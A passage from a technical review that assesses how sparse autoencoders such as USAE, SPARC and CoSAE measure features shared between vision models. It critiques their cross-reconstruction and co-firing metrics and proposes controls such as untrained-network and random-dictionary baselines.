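Every cross-reconstruction had a positive R², though self-reconstruction was always better. On ImageNet's validation images, the USAE reached an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. Separate autoencoders averaged about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so sharing a code seems to have lowered R² least for DINOv2. The USAE also worked on photographs of faces, which are unlike its training data, with an R² of 0.75 for DINOv2, 0.52 for SigLIP and 0.45 for the ViT.

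A single strong feature could be enough to produce a positive cross R², as in A* and C*. To find out which latents the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues examined when each latent fires.

### Firing entropy and co-firing

A latent fires for model i on a patch if its value exceeds a small threshold. Let F_i be the number of patches on which it fires for model i, and let p_i be F_i divided by the total for all M models. The firing entropy of the latent is

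FE = −(Σ_i p_i·log p_i) / log M

With three models, the entropy is 1 if the latent fires equally often for all of them and 0 if it fires for only one. If it fires equally often for two models and never for the third, the entropy is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63.

More than 1,000 latents had an entropy close to 1. A second group had values around 0.6, as expected for latents that fire mainly for two of the three models. Few latents had values below 0.2.

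Firing entropy compares only how often a latent fires, so a latent could fire on dogs in one model and on boats in another and still have an entropy of 1. The co-fire proportion checks for this. If C is the number of patches on which the latent fires for all the models at once, then

CFP_i = C / F_i

Three invented latents show the difference.

| Latent | Fires for DINOv2 | Fires for SigLIP | Fires for ViT | Fires for all three | Entropy | Co-fire proportion (DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT) |
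|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mismatched | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Grass | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.25, 1, 1 |

In the real USAE, roughly the 100 most important latents co-fired 50–80% of the time, and the proportion declined gradually for less important latents. The average proportion was 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for the ViT and 0.266 for DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the ViT therefore share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2.

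The measure can't support that conclusion by itself. For any one latent, C is the same for all three models, so a lower proportion for DINOv2 only means the latent fires more often in that model, as "grass" does in the table. Showing that SigLIP and the ViT have more in common would require counting how often latents fire together in each pair of models.

The co-fire proportion also has a chance level that depends on how common the latent is. If a latent fires at random on a share p of the patches in each of three models, its expected co-fire proportion is p². This is 0.01% for a latent that fires on 1% of patches, but 64% for one that fires on 80%. A proportion of 60% is therefore strong evidence that the models share a feature if the latent is rare, but no evidence if it fires on nearly every patch.

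### Importance and frequency

Thasarathan and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its energy, which is the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction:

Energy = ‖mean(z)·d‖²

Here z is the latent's value on each patch, including zeros, and d is its decoder direction. The number of co-fires correlated with energy at r = 0.63 across all latents and at r = 0.89 across those with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

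Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because both quantities increase with how often a latent fires. Suppose two latents have the same value when active and decoder directions of the same length, and each co-fires half of the times it fires, but one fires on 1% of patches and the other on 10%. The second has ten times as many co-fires and a hundred times the energy, although the models agree equally well on both. Comparing energy with co-firing among latents that fire equally often would show how much of the correlation remains.

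### Comparison with separate dictionaries

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model to see whether joint training changes the features found. They matched each autoencoder's decoder directions one-to-one with the USAE's directions for the same model.

The share of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5 was 38% for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Random directions with the same mean and variance as the real ones produced no matches. The 0.5 threshold is more lenient than the commonly used 0.7.

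Thasarathan and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. They may be right, but ordinary autoencoders also differ from one random seed to another. Without the match rate between two ordinary autoencoders from this study, we can't tell how many unmatched latents are due to joint training.

The latents that co-fired most had closer matches in the separately trained dictionaries. For the top 1,000, the average cosine similarity was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. This is better evidence that the USAE's most widely shared latents are real features of each model, because autoencoders trained on one model alone found similar directions.

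### Latents that fire for only one model

Latents with low firing entropy are candidates for features that only one model has. Several that fired only for DINOv2 responded to perspective and depth:

- lines and edges that converge on a vanishing point
- scenes tilted or viewed at an angle, with separate latents for left and right
- groups of objects at different distances
- surfaces that slope uphill in the background
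- corners and top faces of box-shaped objects.

Thasarathan and colleagues think DINOv2's training explains these latents. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to different crops of one image and to predict hidden patches, and information about the shape of a scene could help with both tasks. Some latents specific to SigLIP, which learns from images and text, responded to an object and to writing about it. One fired on star shapes and on the printed word "star", and another on musical instruments and written notes.

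These explanations are plausible, but a latent that fires only for DINOv2 doesn't prove that SigLIP and the ViT lack the feature. Their encoders could represent converging lines with a different latent or spread them over several, or the latent's score could be too low for the TopK rule to keep it. Training a linear classifier on SigLIP's activations to predict when the DINOv2 latent fires would directly test whether SigLIP has the feature.

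The list of model-specific latents is probably incomplete too, because training favours shared features. The number of active latents is limited, and a shared latent can lower all three reconstruction errors in the loss, while a latent useful only for DINOv2 can lower just one.

### Coordinated activation maximization

Co-firing shows that a latent responds to the same patches in several models, but not whether the models respond to the same aspect of those patches. Thasarathan and colleagues investigate this by creating images. Activation maximization is an older technique that starts from an image and repeatedly changes it to make a chosen unit more active. The coordinated version does this for the same latent k in every model, with a separate image for each:

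x_i* = the image x that maximises z_k(x) − λR(x)

Here z_k(x) is the value that model i's encoder gives latent k, and R penalises images that look unnatural. To keep the images more natural, they fixed the strengths of each image's frequency components and changed only the phases, which determine where patterns appear.

The resulting images often showed recognisable versions of one concept, such as curves, crosses, keypads or objects seen from above. However, DINOv2's images showed simple patterns at a much larger scale than the other two models' images did, and its latent for curves responded more strongly to large curves in photographs. Another latent appeared to represent brown grass, but for some models the generated image also contained birds.

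This kind of evidence helps find differences that a co-firing rate would not show. It is weaker as proof that two models share a feature, because people judge the resemblance by eye and the result depends on the method used to keep the images natural.

### Choosing the active latents jointly

A USAE lets each encoder choose its own active latents. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, replace this with a joint choice, which they call Global TopK:

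1. Each model's encoder gives every latent a score.
2. Add up each latent's scores across the models.
3. Select the k latents with the highest totals.
4. In each model's code, keep that model's own scores for the selected latents, and set negative scores and all other latents to zero.

Suppose k = 1 and there are three latents. CLIP gives them scores of 5, 4 and 0, and DINOv2 gives them 0, 4 and 5. With separate selection, CLIP would use the first latent and DINOv2 the third. Joint selection adds the scores, giving 5, 8 and 5, so both models use the second. The models still have separate codes, because a latent can have a different value in each.

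SPARC adds a cross-reconstruction loss to the self-reconstruction loss and computes all M² reconstructions at every step. This takes more computation per step than training a USAE, but training on stored activations from three encoders took under 25 minutes on one H100 GPU.

The main experiment compared DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder on Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs. The text encoder processed a caption for each photograph, so the results don't come from vision models alone. Each encoder supplied one vector for the whole image or caption instead of separate patch tokens. The autoencoder had 8,192 latents, with up to 64 active at a time.

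To measure whether a latent means the same thing in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues find the 50 test images that activate it most in each model and count the labels on those images. If a_c and b_c are the counts for label c, the label overlap is

J = Σ_c min(a_c, b_c) / Σ_c max(a_c, b_c)

For example, if one model's images have 40 "dog" labels and 10 "cat" labels, and the other's have 30 "dog" and 20 "grass", the overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. The table gives the averages for SPARC, for versions without one or both of its parts, and for a USAE they trained on the same data. A latent counts as live in a model if it ever fires there.

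| Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction loss | Label overlap | Live in all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (SPARC) | Yes | 0.80 | 84% |
| Joint | No | 0.73 | 98% |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 | 44% |
| Separate | No | 0.17 | 86% |
| Separate (USAE) | Yes, from one random source at a time | 0.22 | 45% |

The version with separate selection and no cross-reconstruction loss serves as a baseline. Nothing in its training links latent 7 in one model to latent 7 in another, so its overlap of 0.17 is about what unrelated latents produce. The overlap is above zero because some labels are common in any set of photographs. Rescaling the scores so that 0.17 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1 gives SPARC 0.76 and the USAE 0.06, so on this measure the USAE's latents were barely better aligned than chance.

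Dead latents may account for some of the difference. In the USAE, 39% of latents never fired for the text encoder, 31% for CLIP's image encoder and 9% for DINOv2. If a latent that is dead in either model gets an overlap of zero, the average overlap over the remaining pairs would still differ widely, at about 0.38 for the USAE and 0.95 for SPARC.

### Overlap that comes from the selection rule

According to the table, most of SPARC's advantage comes from joint selection, which raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.73 even without a cross-reconstruction loss. But joint selection produces some overlap by construction. Suppose DINOv2 gives a latent a score of 5 on pictures of dogs and 0 on everything else, while CLIP gives it a score of 0.1 on every picture. CLIP's score contains no information about dogs, and with separate selection the latent would hardly ever be active in CLIP. With joint selection,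 DINOv2's high score makes the latent active in both models whenever there is a dog. The 50 images that most activate the latent in CLIP are then all pictures of dogs, so the label overlap is high.

Joint selection raises the score, but it also affects what the encoders and decoders learn. Both models must be rebuilt from the same few latents, so training favours latents that are useful to both. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe this as a structural constraint, and it may be a sensible one for building a common vocabulary. However, an overlap of 0.80 is hard to interpret as a test of whether two models already encode the same features, because it reflects both what the models have in common and what the selection rule imposes on them. Letting each trained encoder select its own latents on the test images would separate the two.

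Other results in the paper suggest that the practical gain is smaller than the overlap scores imply. In one test, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used an object's name as text and made a heatmap of where DINOv2's code matched the text's code. They scored each heatmap against the object's true outline by dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. The average score was 0.143 with joint selection, 0.129 with separate selection and 0.100 for the USAE. CLIP reached 0.157 when its own image and text vectors were compared directly. Joint selection tripled the label overlap but improved this score by only about a tenth.

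Joint selection also did not make single latents better at detecting labelled objects. For each of 432 labels, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found the latent that best predicted the label and measured its prediction loss (guessing gives 0.69). With the cross-reconstruction loss, joint selection gave 0.54 for both image encoders, while separate selection gave 0.50 for CLIP and 0.52 for DINOv2. The USAE did worse, at 0.64 for CLIP and 0.65 for DINOv2.

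### Cross R² when the target helps to choose the code

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also report a mean cross R² of 0.513 for SPARC, compared with 0.292 for the USAE, but these numbers don't measure the same thing. To compute SPARC's R² from CLIP to DINOv2, they decode CLIP's code into DINOv2's activations. Their definition of CLIP's code includes the joint selection step, so DINOv2's own activations help determine which of CLIP's latents are active. In the USAE, the code depends only on the source model.

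This gives the decoder information about the answer. There are so many ways to choose 64 latents out of 8,192 that the choice alone can carry more than 500 bits about each image. How much of that information comes from the target is unknown, but a cross R² that relies on this choice can't show how well the source alone predicts the target. A fair comparison would select the latents using only the source's scores.

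The USAE in this comparison also reconstructed DINOv2 poorly. The table gives R² for each target, with the cross value averaged over the two possible sources.

| Target | SPARC, self | SPARC, cross | USAE, self | USAE, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP images | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| CLIP text | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The original USAE study reached a self-reconstruction of 0.77 for DINOv2, so the 0.11 here suggests that the baseline trained badly on these activations. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the official code with the same numbers of latents, active latents and training passes as SPARC, but their setup differed from the original in its data, learning rate and use of one vector per image. A difference in scale between the encoders' activations could also have contributed if the new setup didn't standardise them as the original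 did.

For the two CLIP encoders, SPARC and the USAE have similar ratios of cross R² to self R². The ratio is about 80% for images with both methods, and for text it is 72% with SPARC and 75% with the USAE. Much of SPARC's higher cross R² on these targets therefore reflects better reconstruction in general rather than better transfer between models.

In a larger experiment with ten encoders, the USAE's R² for predicting E5, a text encoder, was 0.79 whichever encoder supplied the code. DINOv2, which processes only the picture, appeared to predict E5's representation of the caption as well as CLIP's text encoder did. A score that hardly depends on the source probably reflects something common to all the inputs, such as an average vector. But predicting the average should score zero under the stated formula, which is another reason to be cautious about the baseline.

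Results for image encoders alone are more relevant to vision models, though they have the same selection problem. With CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, a supervised ViT and Swin (a vision transformer that processes the image in local windows), SPARC's cross R² ranged from 0.47 to 0.63 and averaged 0.53, compared with 0.65 for self-reconstruction. SPARC reconstructed CLIP best from the code of SigLIP, which is trained similarly. The R² was 0.63, close to the 0.70 from CLIP's own code, while the ViT's code gave 0.54.

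SPARC did not train reliably with every combination of encoders. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used only DINOv2, Swin and the ViT, the R² for reconstructing Swin's features was −1.57, even from Swin's own code. With five image encoders it was 0.58, so the failure seems to come from that training run and not from Swin's features. Sharing one code among more encoders also worsened DINOv2's self-reconstruction, which fell from 0.69 with three encoders to 0.38 with ten, half of which processed text.

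### Self-reconstruction as a ceiling for transfer

*MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compares self- and cross-reconstruction as part of its evaluation. It studies pathology encoders, which turn microscope images of tissue into vectors. Twelve of the encoders process small patches of tissue and six process whole slides. The shared code is dense, so all 64 of its numbers can be active at once.

To transfer a patch from encoder A to encoder B, they map A's vector for the patch into the shared code, decode it into B's space, and compare the result with B's own vector for that patch. They then repeat the procedure with A as both source and target. This self round trip measures how much information the small code loses without any transfer.

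| | R² | Correct patch ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Self round trip | 0.563 | 81% |
| Transfer to another encoder | 0.393 | 47% |

The last column shows how often the decoded vector was closer to the right patch than to any of the other 4,999 candidates. Without alignment, this happened at about the chance rate, 0.02%. Transfer left 61% of the variance unexplained, compared with 44% for the self round trip, so moving to a different encoder added only 17 percentage points.

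The gap also depends on direction. Transfer into an encoder called Virchow was consistently easier than transfer into another called H-optimus-0.

Chanda and Madiraju compared five ways of building the shared space, including a version of CCA for several models, a version of Procrustes alignment and an autoencoder with a code agreement loss. They found a tradeoff between preserving each encoder's information and making the codes agree. Procrustes alignment gave the best self-reconstruction, with an R² of 0.588, but different encoders' codes for the same patch had an average cosine of only 0.67. The CCA method raised that cosine to 0.96, and comparing its codes directly ranked the correct patch first 99.7% of the time. Reconstruction and agreement need to be measured separately, because codes can agree almost perfectly after discarding much of what each encoder represents.

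Their similarity scores are also a real example of the problem with wide layers. One set had 369 slides, and the slide encoders' vectors had 512 to 1,280 numbers. PWCCA was 1.000 for every pair of encoders, while linear CKA ranged from 0.36 to 0.74. Chanda and Madiraju therefore interpreted the CCA scores cautiously.

Other measures suggested that the encoders agree more on coarse structure than on detail. For five patch encoders, average linear CKA fell from 0.61 at 5× magnification to 0.55 at 20×. In all 42 comparisons across image settings and scores, encoders trained with the same kind of objective were more alike than encoders trained with different kinds. Sharing an architecture had a less consistent effect. Virchow and its successor Virchow2 have the same basic architecture, but their linear CKA at 20× was 0.32, the lowest of any pair in their group.

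These results are about shared information and geometry, not individual features, because the shared code is dense. The self round trip can also be used with a sparse code, provided the source alone determines which latents are active.

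## Testing whether a shared latent is a shared feature

A paired autoencoder can predict one layer from another without using the same latents for both. The two layers' codes can also agree closely while representing little of either layer. Dhimoila and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that scores cross-reconstruction and code agreement separately, and used it to test what each training loss achieves.

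### How the benchmark separates the two scores

The benchmark, InterVenchA, adapts a set of tests for autoencoders on language models. Each test starts in one model and transfers to another:

- Reconstruction: decode model 1's code into model 2 and compute R². A related score measures how much of model 2's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces its real activations.
- Probing: train an ImageNet classifier that uses only a few of model 1's latents, then apply it to model 2.
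- Unlearning: find the latents that reveal facial attributes in photographs of celebrities, set them to zero, and check whether ImageNet accuracy survives.
- Targeted editing: set to zero the latents that matter for ten ImageNet classes, and check whether accuracy on the other classes survives.

The last two tests score an edit by multiplying the share of accuracy it keeps where it should keep it by the share it removes where it should remove it. For example, an edit that keeps 90% of the accuracy on the other classes and removes 80% of the accuracy on the ten chosen classes scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

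Probing and both kinds of editing come in two versions. Suppose a classifier gives the weight α_k to latent k. In the code version, the classifier computes Σ_k α_k·z_k from model 1's code, and the researchers apply the same weights to model 2's code. This works only if both encoders use latent k for the same thing. In the dictionary version, the weights define a direction in model 1's activation space, Σ_k α_k·d_(k,1), and the transferred classifier uses the direction Σ_k α_k·d_(k,2) in model 2. This version doesn't use the encoders, so it can work even if they use latent k for different things.

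The cross-reconstruction score averages the reconstruction tests and the dictionary versions of the other tests. The agreement score averages the code versions of those other tests. An extraction score averages all the tests within each model, without any transfer.

Dhimoila and colleagues set the editing scores to zero whenever the matching classifier's accuracy is below a threshold of about 10%. An agreement score of 0.000 therefore means the transferred classifier did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. It doesn't prove that every latent differed.

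### What each loss achieved

The main experiment used a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP on ImageNet. The table also gives the R² of a full cycle from one model to another and back.

| Training losses | Extraction | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement | Cycle R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reconstruction only | 0.913 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| With cross-reconstruction | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 | 0.121 |
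| With code agreement | 0.576 | 0.055 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| With cycle | 0.918 | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.390 |

Training on cross-reconstruction gave good cross-reconstruction but little agreement. This fits the failure described earlier, in which each decoder copies a feature's direction into a second latent instead of the encoders learning to use the same latent.

Training on agreement gave almost no cross-reconstruction. In theory, agreement guarantees cross-reconstruction, but only if agreement is exact and self-reconstruction is perfect, and the autoencoder had neither. Its extraction score fell to 0.576, which is consistent with a partial collapse of the codes. On synthetic data with known features, where extraction stayed nearly perfect, training on agreement gave a cross-reconstruction score of 0.98 and an agreement score of 0.99. Training on cross-reconstruction gave scores of 0.99 for cross-reconstruction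 and 0.00 for agreement on the same data, so the encoders didn't agree even under ideal conditions.

Cycle R² was a poor measure of either kind of alignment. It was 0.561 for autoencoders with no link between them, and lowest for those with the best cross-reconstruction. Training on the cycle loss lowered cycle R², which suggests that this training run went badly. The run is therefore weak evidence about what a cycle loss could achieve, but the linear analysis gives a separate reason to expect that a cycle loss would not produce a useful link.

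### Combining the losses

Dhimoila and colleagues train their Coupled Sparse Autoencoder (CoSAE) with cross-reconstruction and code-agreement losses, plus two distributional losses that don't need matched images. The first compares the two models' code distributions, one latent at a time. The second compares the distribution of cross-reconstructions with that of real activations along many random directions.

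Without matched images, the distributional losses failed, scoring 0.012 for cross-reconstruction and 0.000 for agreement. Like the divergence in *Shared-AE*, they can't rule out wrong pairings between latents with the same distribution. A few matched pairs were enough to identify the correct pairing. The researchers kept one pair in 1,000, or about 1,200 images, and shuffled the rest. They computed the cross-reconstruction and agreement losses on the matched pairs alone and the distributional losses on all the images.

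| Method | Extraction | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-reconstruction and agreement losses, all pairs matched | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| CoSAE, 1 pair in 1,000 matched | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.795 |
| USAE | 0.895 | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, joint code | 0.887 | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.860 | 0.319 | 0.000 |

CoSAE beat the version with all pairs matched, but that version had no distributional losses, so the result doesn't show that fewer pairs are better. With all the losses in place, the share of matched pairs made little difference. When a researcher compares two layers on the same images, every image provides a matched pair, so CoSAE offers only the extra losses in that case.

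The crosscoder's joint code is the same for every model by construction, so its score of 0.794 only shows how well that code works for probing and editing. CoSAE's 0.795 is therefore about as high as perfect agreement would give. When each of the crosscoder's encoders ran alone, agreement fell to zero. Each encoder's code still did well within its own model, with an extraction score of 0.860, so the encoders seem to have relied on different latents.

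CoSAE outperforms the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) only on agreement. Its cross-reconstruction score is just 0.007 higher, and the paper's appendix gives that score as 0.732 instead of 0.738, which would make the two methods equal on this measure.

The same team designed the benchmark and the winning method, and the benchmark rewards the two properties that CoSAE trains for. An independent test would make the ranking more convincing. Most of the tests also depend on ImageNet classes and facial attributes, so a shared feature that doesn't help with those labels, such as perspective, adds little to the scores. Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only proxies for the true features. They also compared different models, so the losses might rank differently for two layers of one model.

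### One dictionary for features with different directions

CoSAE and the USAE give each model its own dictionary. *Same Concept, Different Directions* studies a single dictionary shared by two kinds of representation, the image and text vectors from CLIP and three similar models. These models put images and texts into the same space, so image directions can be meaningfully compared with text directions.

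The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the image vectors and the text vectors. They correlated every image latent with every text latent across matching images and captions, and measured the cosine between the decoder directions. The two latents for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Even among pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the directions typically differed in all four models, and larger versions showed the same pattern.

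Some of the difference may come from the autoencoders, since autoencoders trained separately learn different dictionaries even on the same layer. To test this, a researcher could train two autoencoders with different seeds on the image vectors alone and check whether their most correlated latents point in more similar directions.

If the directions really differ, a single dictionary has to compromise. Suppose a concept has the direction φ in images and ψ in texts, both of length one, with cosine ρ. A dictionary that gives the concept one latent does best with a direction halfway between them, which loses the following share of the squared length on each side:

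(1 − ρ)/2

This loss is 21% for baseball and 15% for s1, whose directions in the toy layers A and B are 45 degrees apart. A dictionary with separate latents for φ and ψ avoids the loss, but the same concept then activates different latents in images and texts. The paper proves that ordinary reconstruction training favors separate latents if the features are very sparse and the dictionary has enough latents. If the dictionary has too few, it merges directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept.

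Rewarding agreement during training can force both directions into one latent, but at the cost of reconstruction. For a reward equal to λ times the dot product of the two codes, and a single concept, the solution switches from two latents to one when

λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

This threshold is 0.53 for baseball. Below it, a shared feature looks like two private ones, and above it, the learned direction is wrong for both sides.

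The paper's alternative is to train the autoencoders separately and then match their latents one-to-one by correlation. In CLIP, retrieving an image's caption with the matched codes succeeded on the first try 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best of three shared dictionaries and almost never without matching. Reconstruction was also slightly better than with any shared dictionary. But the shared dictionary with the strongest agreement loss was more accurate at assigning ImageNet photographs to class names, at 26.6% compared with 25.1% for the matched autoencoders, and at 53.9% compared with 42.4% in the largest model tested.

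These results are an argument against a shared dictionary. They don't count against joint training, because a paired autoencoder can store φ in one decoder and ψ in the other.

### A ceiling from two copies of one layer

Even with the right design, a cross R² of 0.60 or an agreement score of 0.80 means little unless a researcher also knows the method's scores for layers that share all their features and for layers that share no learned features. Both can be measured with extra training runs.

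To measure the ceiling, the researcher makes two copies of the target layer and gives each its own encoder and decoder. These start from different random weights but train with the same losses, dictionary size and images as the real comparison. Both copies contain exactly the same features, so any shortfall in the cross R² between them must come from the method. This cross R² is the ceiling for predicting that layer. The other layer needs its own ceiling, because layers differ in how well a sparse code can rebuild them.

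This ceiling is more informative than the original pair's self-reconstruction R² because it reflects how hard it is to train two encoders to produce the same code. The same run also gives ceilings for code agreement and co-firing.

Repeating the real comparison with several seeds also helps. A latent that links the two layers in only one run out of five is a weak candidate for a shared feature, however well it scores in that run.

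### Shuffled images

If the researcher shuffles one layer's images before training, this destroys every real relation between the layers, and the best possible cross-reconstruction is the target layer's mean. Cross R² on held-out images should then be about zero or slightly below. A clearly positive value means there is a leak. For example, the target's own activations may help select the active latents, as they do in SPARC.

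Shuffling only the test images, after normal training, takes less work but doesn't give a useful floor for R². Suppose the cross-reconstruction has an R² of 0.60 and its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. The predictions then have 60% of the target's variance. Once they belong to the wrong images, their squared error is the target's variance plus their own, which gives

R² = 1 − (1 + 0.60) = −0.60

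A better cross-reconstruction produces a lower shuffled score. For co-firing, however, shuffling the test images gives the right comparison, because it leaves only the overlap due to chance.

### An untrained network

Shuffling removes too much for some purposes, because it also removes the similarity that comes from processing the same input. Two untrained networks that process the same photograph already have its brightness, colours and edges in common. To measure how much of a score comes from the shared input, a researcher can replace one of the networks with a copy that has the same architecture but random weights.

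In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why this control matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, then compared the latents' automated interpretability scores.

In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues fed random noise into a trained model in place of its word vectors. This suggests that much of what made the latents interpretable was already in the text. Language is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and a random network may preserve that structure. It may also add sparse structure, and the experiments don't show which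 explanation is right.

Heap and colleagues could, however, separate trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. This spread increased with depth in trained networks, as latents responded less to particular words, while most latents in random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. The control's results also vary between models. The scores of trained and random networks were farther apart in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

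Two vision models could share many interpretable latents without having learned the same things. Comparing them with an untrained network can rule this out, but a high interpretability score for a shared latent doesn't.

The choice of random weights affects the result. Heap and colleagues tried the models' weights from before training, and weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The weights with matched mean and variance gave results closer to those of the trained models, so they are the stricter baseline.

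The right untrained network also depends on the comparison. For layers from two different models, the researcher can randomise the source and keep the trained target, to measure how well a random transformation of the image predicts the target. For two layers of one transformer, this control misses the effect of the residual connections, so the researcher should take both layers from the same untrained network.

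A score above this baseline shows that training added to the similarity. Shared latents may still be real features if the score is only at the baseline. For example, brightness may be a real feature of both layers even though neither network had to learn it.

### Random dictionaries

An autoencoder can also do well on a trained network without having learned most of its dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built three restricted versions of each autoencoder. They froze the decoder directions at random values in the first and froze the encoder in the second. In the third, they let the decoder directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

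| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The causal editing test checks whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output and leaves others alone. The handicapped autoencoders did as well on this test as the trained ones, even though it is usually the most trusted kind of evidence. Intervention tests therefore need a baseline as much as reconstruction scores do.

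The third version still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting direction. Its results show that good scores don't require large changes to the dictionary, but they don't show that the final directions are meaningless.

A synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because the true features were known. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

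When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3, although BatchTopK still explained about two-thirds of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents for each input. CoSAE and the other autoencoders in the audit by Dhimoila and colleagues use BatchTopK, so a dictionary could score well in that audit and still miss most of the true features. The synthetic data had far more features per dimension than the toy layers used here, and nobody knows which is closer to a real vision model.

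A researcher can apply the same control to a pair of layers by freezing both decoders at random directions and training only the encoders. If the resulting latents fire together and transfer edits about as well as the learned ones, then scores for co-firing and edit transfer aren't evidence that the learned latents are shared features.

### Rescaled variance and new images

Cross R² gives more weight to strong features, so the comparison should be repeated with a different weighting. One way is to divide each layer's principal components by their standard deviations before training, to give each component a variance of one. For A* = (10·s1, s2, s3) and C* = (10·s1, s4, s5), this lowers the cross R² from 0.98 to 0.33, which is the true fraction of features the layers share.

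Full rescaling can go too far in a real layer because it gives components that are mostly noise the same weight as the rest. A gentler option is to remove only the largest components, one at a time, as in the bypass for massive activations, and measure how far cross R² falls.

New kinds of images can also reveal whether a shared latent responds to different things in each layer that usually appear together. Suppose a latent responds to grass in one layer and to cows in the other. On photographs of farms, it will be active in both layers on nearly the same images, so more held-out data from the same collection won't reveal the difference, but photographs of cows on beaches or lawns without cows will. For the most important shared latents, a researcher can list what usually appears with the supposed feature and look for images that contain only one of the two.

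### Removing the latent from each layer

The remaining control tests whether later layers use the latent in the same way. For latent k, the researcher subtracts its contribution from layer 1,

x_1′ = x_1 − z_k·d_(k,1)

and runs the rest of the network. Here z_k is the value that layer 1's own encoder gives the latent. As in the interventions by Stevens and colleagues, this leaves the reconstruction error in place. The change in the output is a list of numbers, one for each class. The researcher then does the same in layer 2 and correlates the two lists of changes across many images.

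If the layers belong to different models, the models need comparable outputs. DINOv2 has no classifier, but a researcher can train a linear one on its activations, as Dhimoila and colleagues did when measuring performance on ImageNet.

If both layers belong to the same model, the researcher can also remove the latent from the earlier layer, encode the later layer again, and check whether latent k has become weaker there. If it has, the later latent depends on the earlier one. If it hasn't, the blocks in between may be computing the later latent from other information, and the two latents may be separate features that happen to respond to the same images.

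Similar effects on the output aren't conclusive without a comparison, because two different latents can have strongly correlated effects. For example, removing "fur" and removing "ears" will both lower a network's score for "dog". The right baseline is the effect of other latents that are active on the same images and contribute about as much to the reconstruction. The two-copies run gives the ceiling, because removing the same feature from two copies of a layer should change the output in the same way.

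### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher compares a late layer of a supervised ViT with a late layer of DINOv2. All the numbers in this example are invented. A paired autoencoder predicts the DINOv2 layer from the ViT's code with a cross R² of 0.60. Two copies of the DINOv2 layer reach 0.78, and an untrained ViT predicts the same layer with an R² of 0.20. The researcher can place the result on a scale from the baseline to the ceiling:

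(0.60 − 0.20) / (0.78 − 0.20) = 0.40/0.58 = 0.69

The trained ViT therefore covers 69% of the distance between an untrained network and a perfect match. This percentage is easier to interpret than 0.60, but it depends on the baseline. If another way of drawing the random weights raised the baseline to 0.40, the result would fall to 53%. The researcher should report all three R² values and their range over several seeds.

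The 0.69 has the same bias towards strong features as the R² values it comes from, so it does not mean that the layers share 69% of their features. It also can't be used to tell whether the two encoders use the same latents. Because it is an average over the whole layer, it doesn't show which individual features are shared.

To find individual features, the researcher has to test individual latents. In the next table, co-firing is the number of images on which a latent is active in both layers, divided by the number on which it is active in at least one layer. The new images are photographs chosen to separate things that usually appear together.

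| Latent | Co-firing, ordinary images | Co-firing, new images | Correlation of effects on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical latent, two copies of one layer | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Stripes | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
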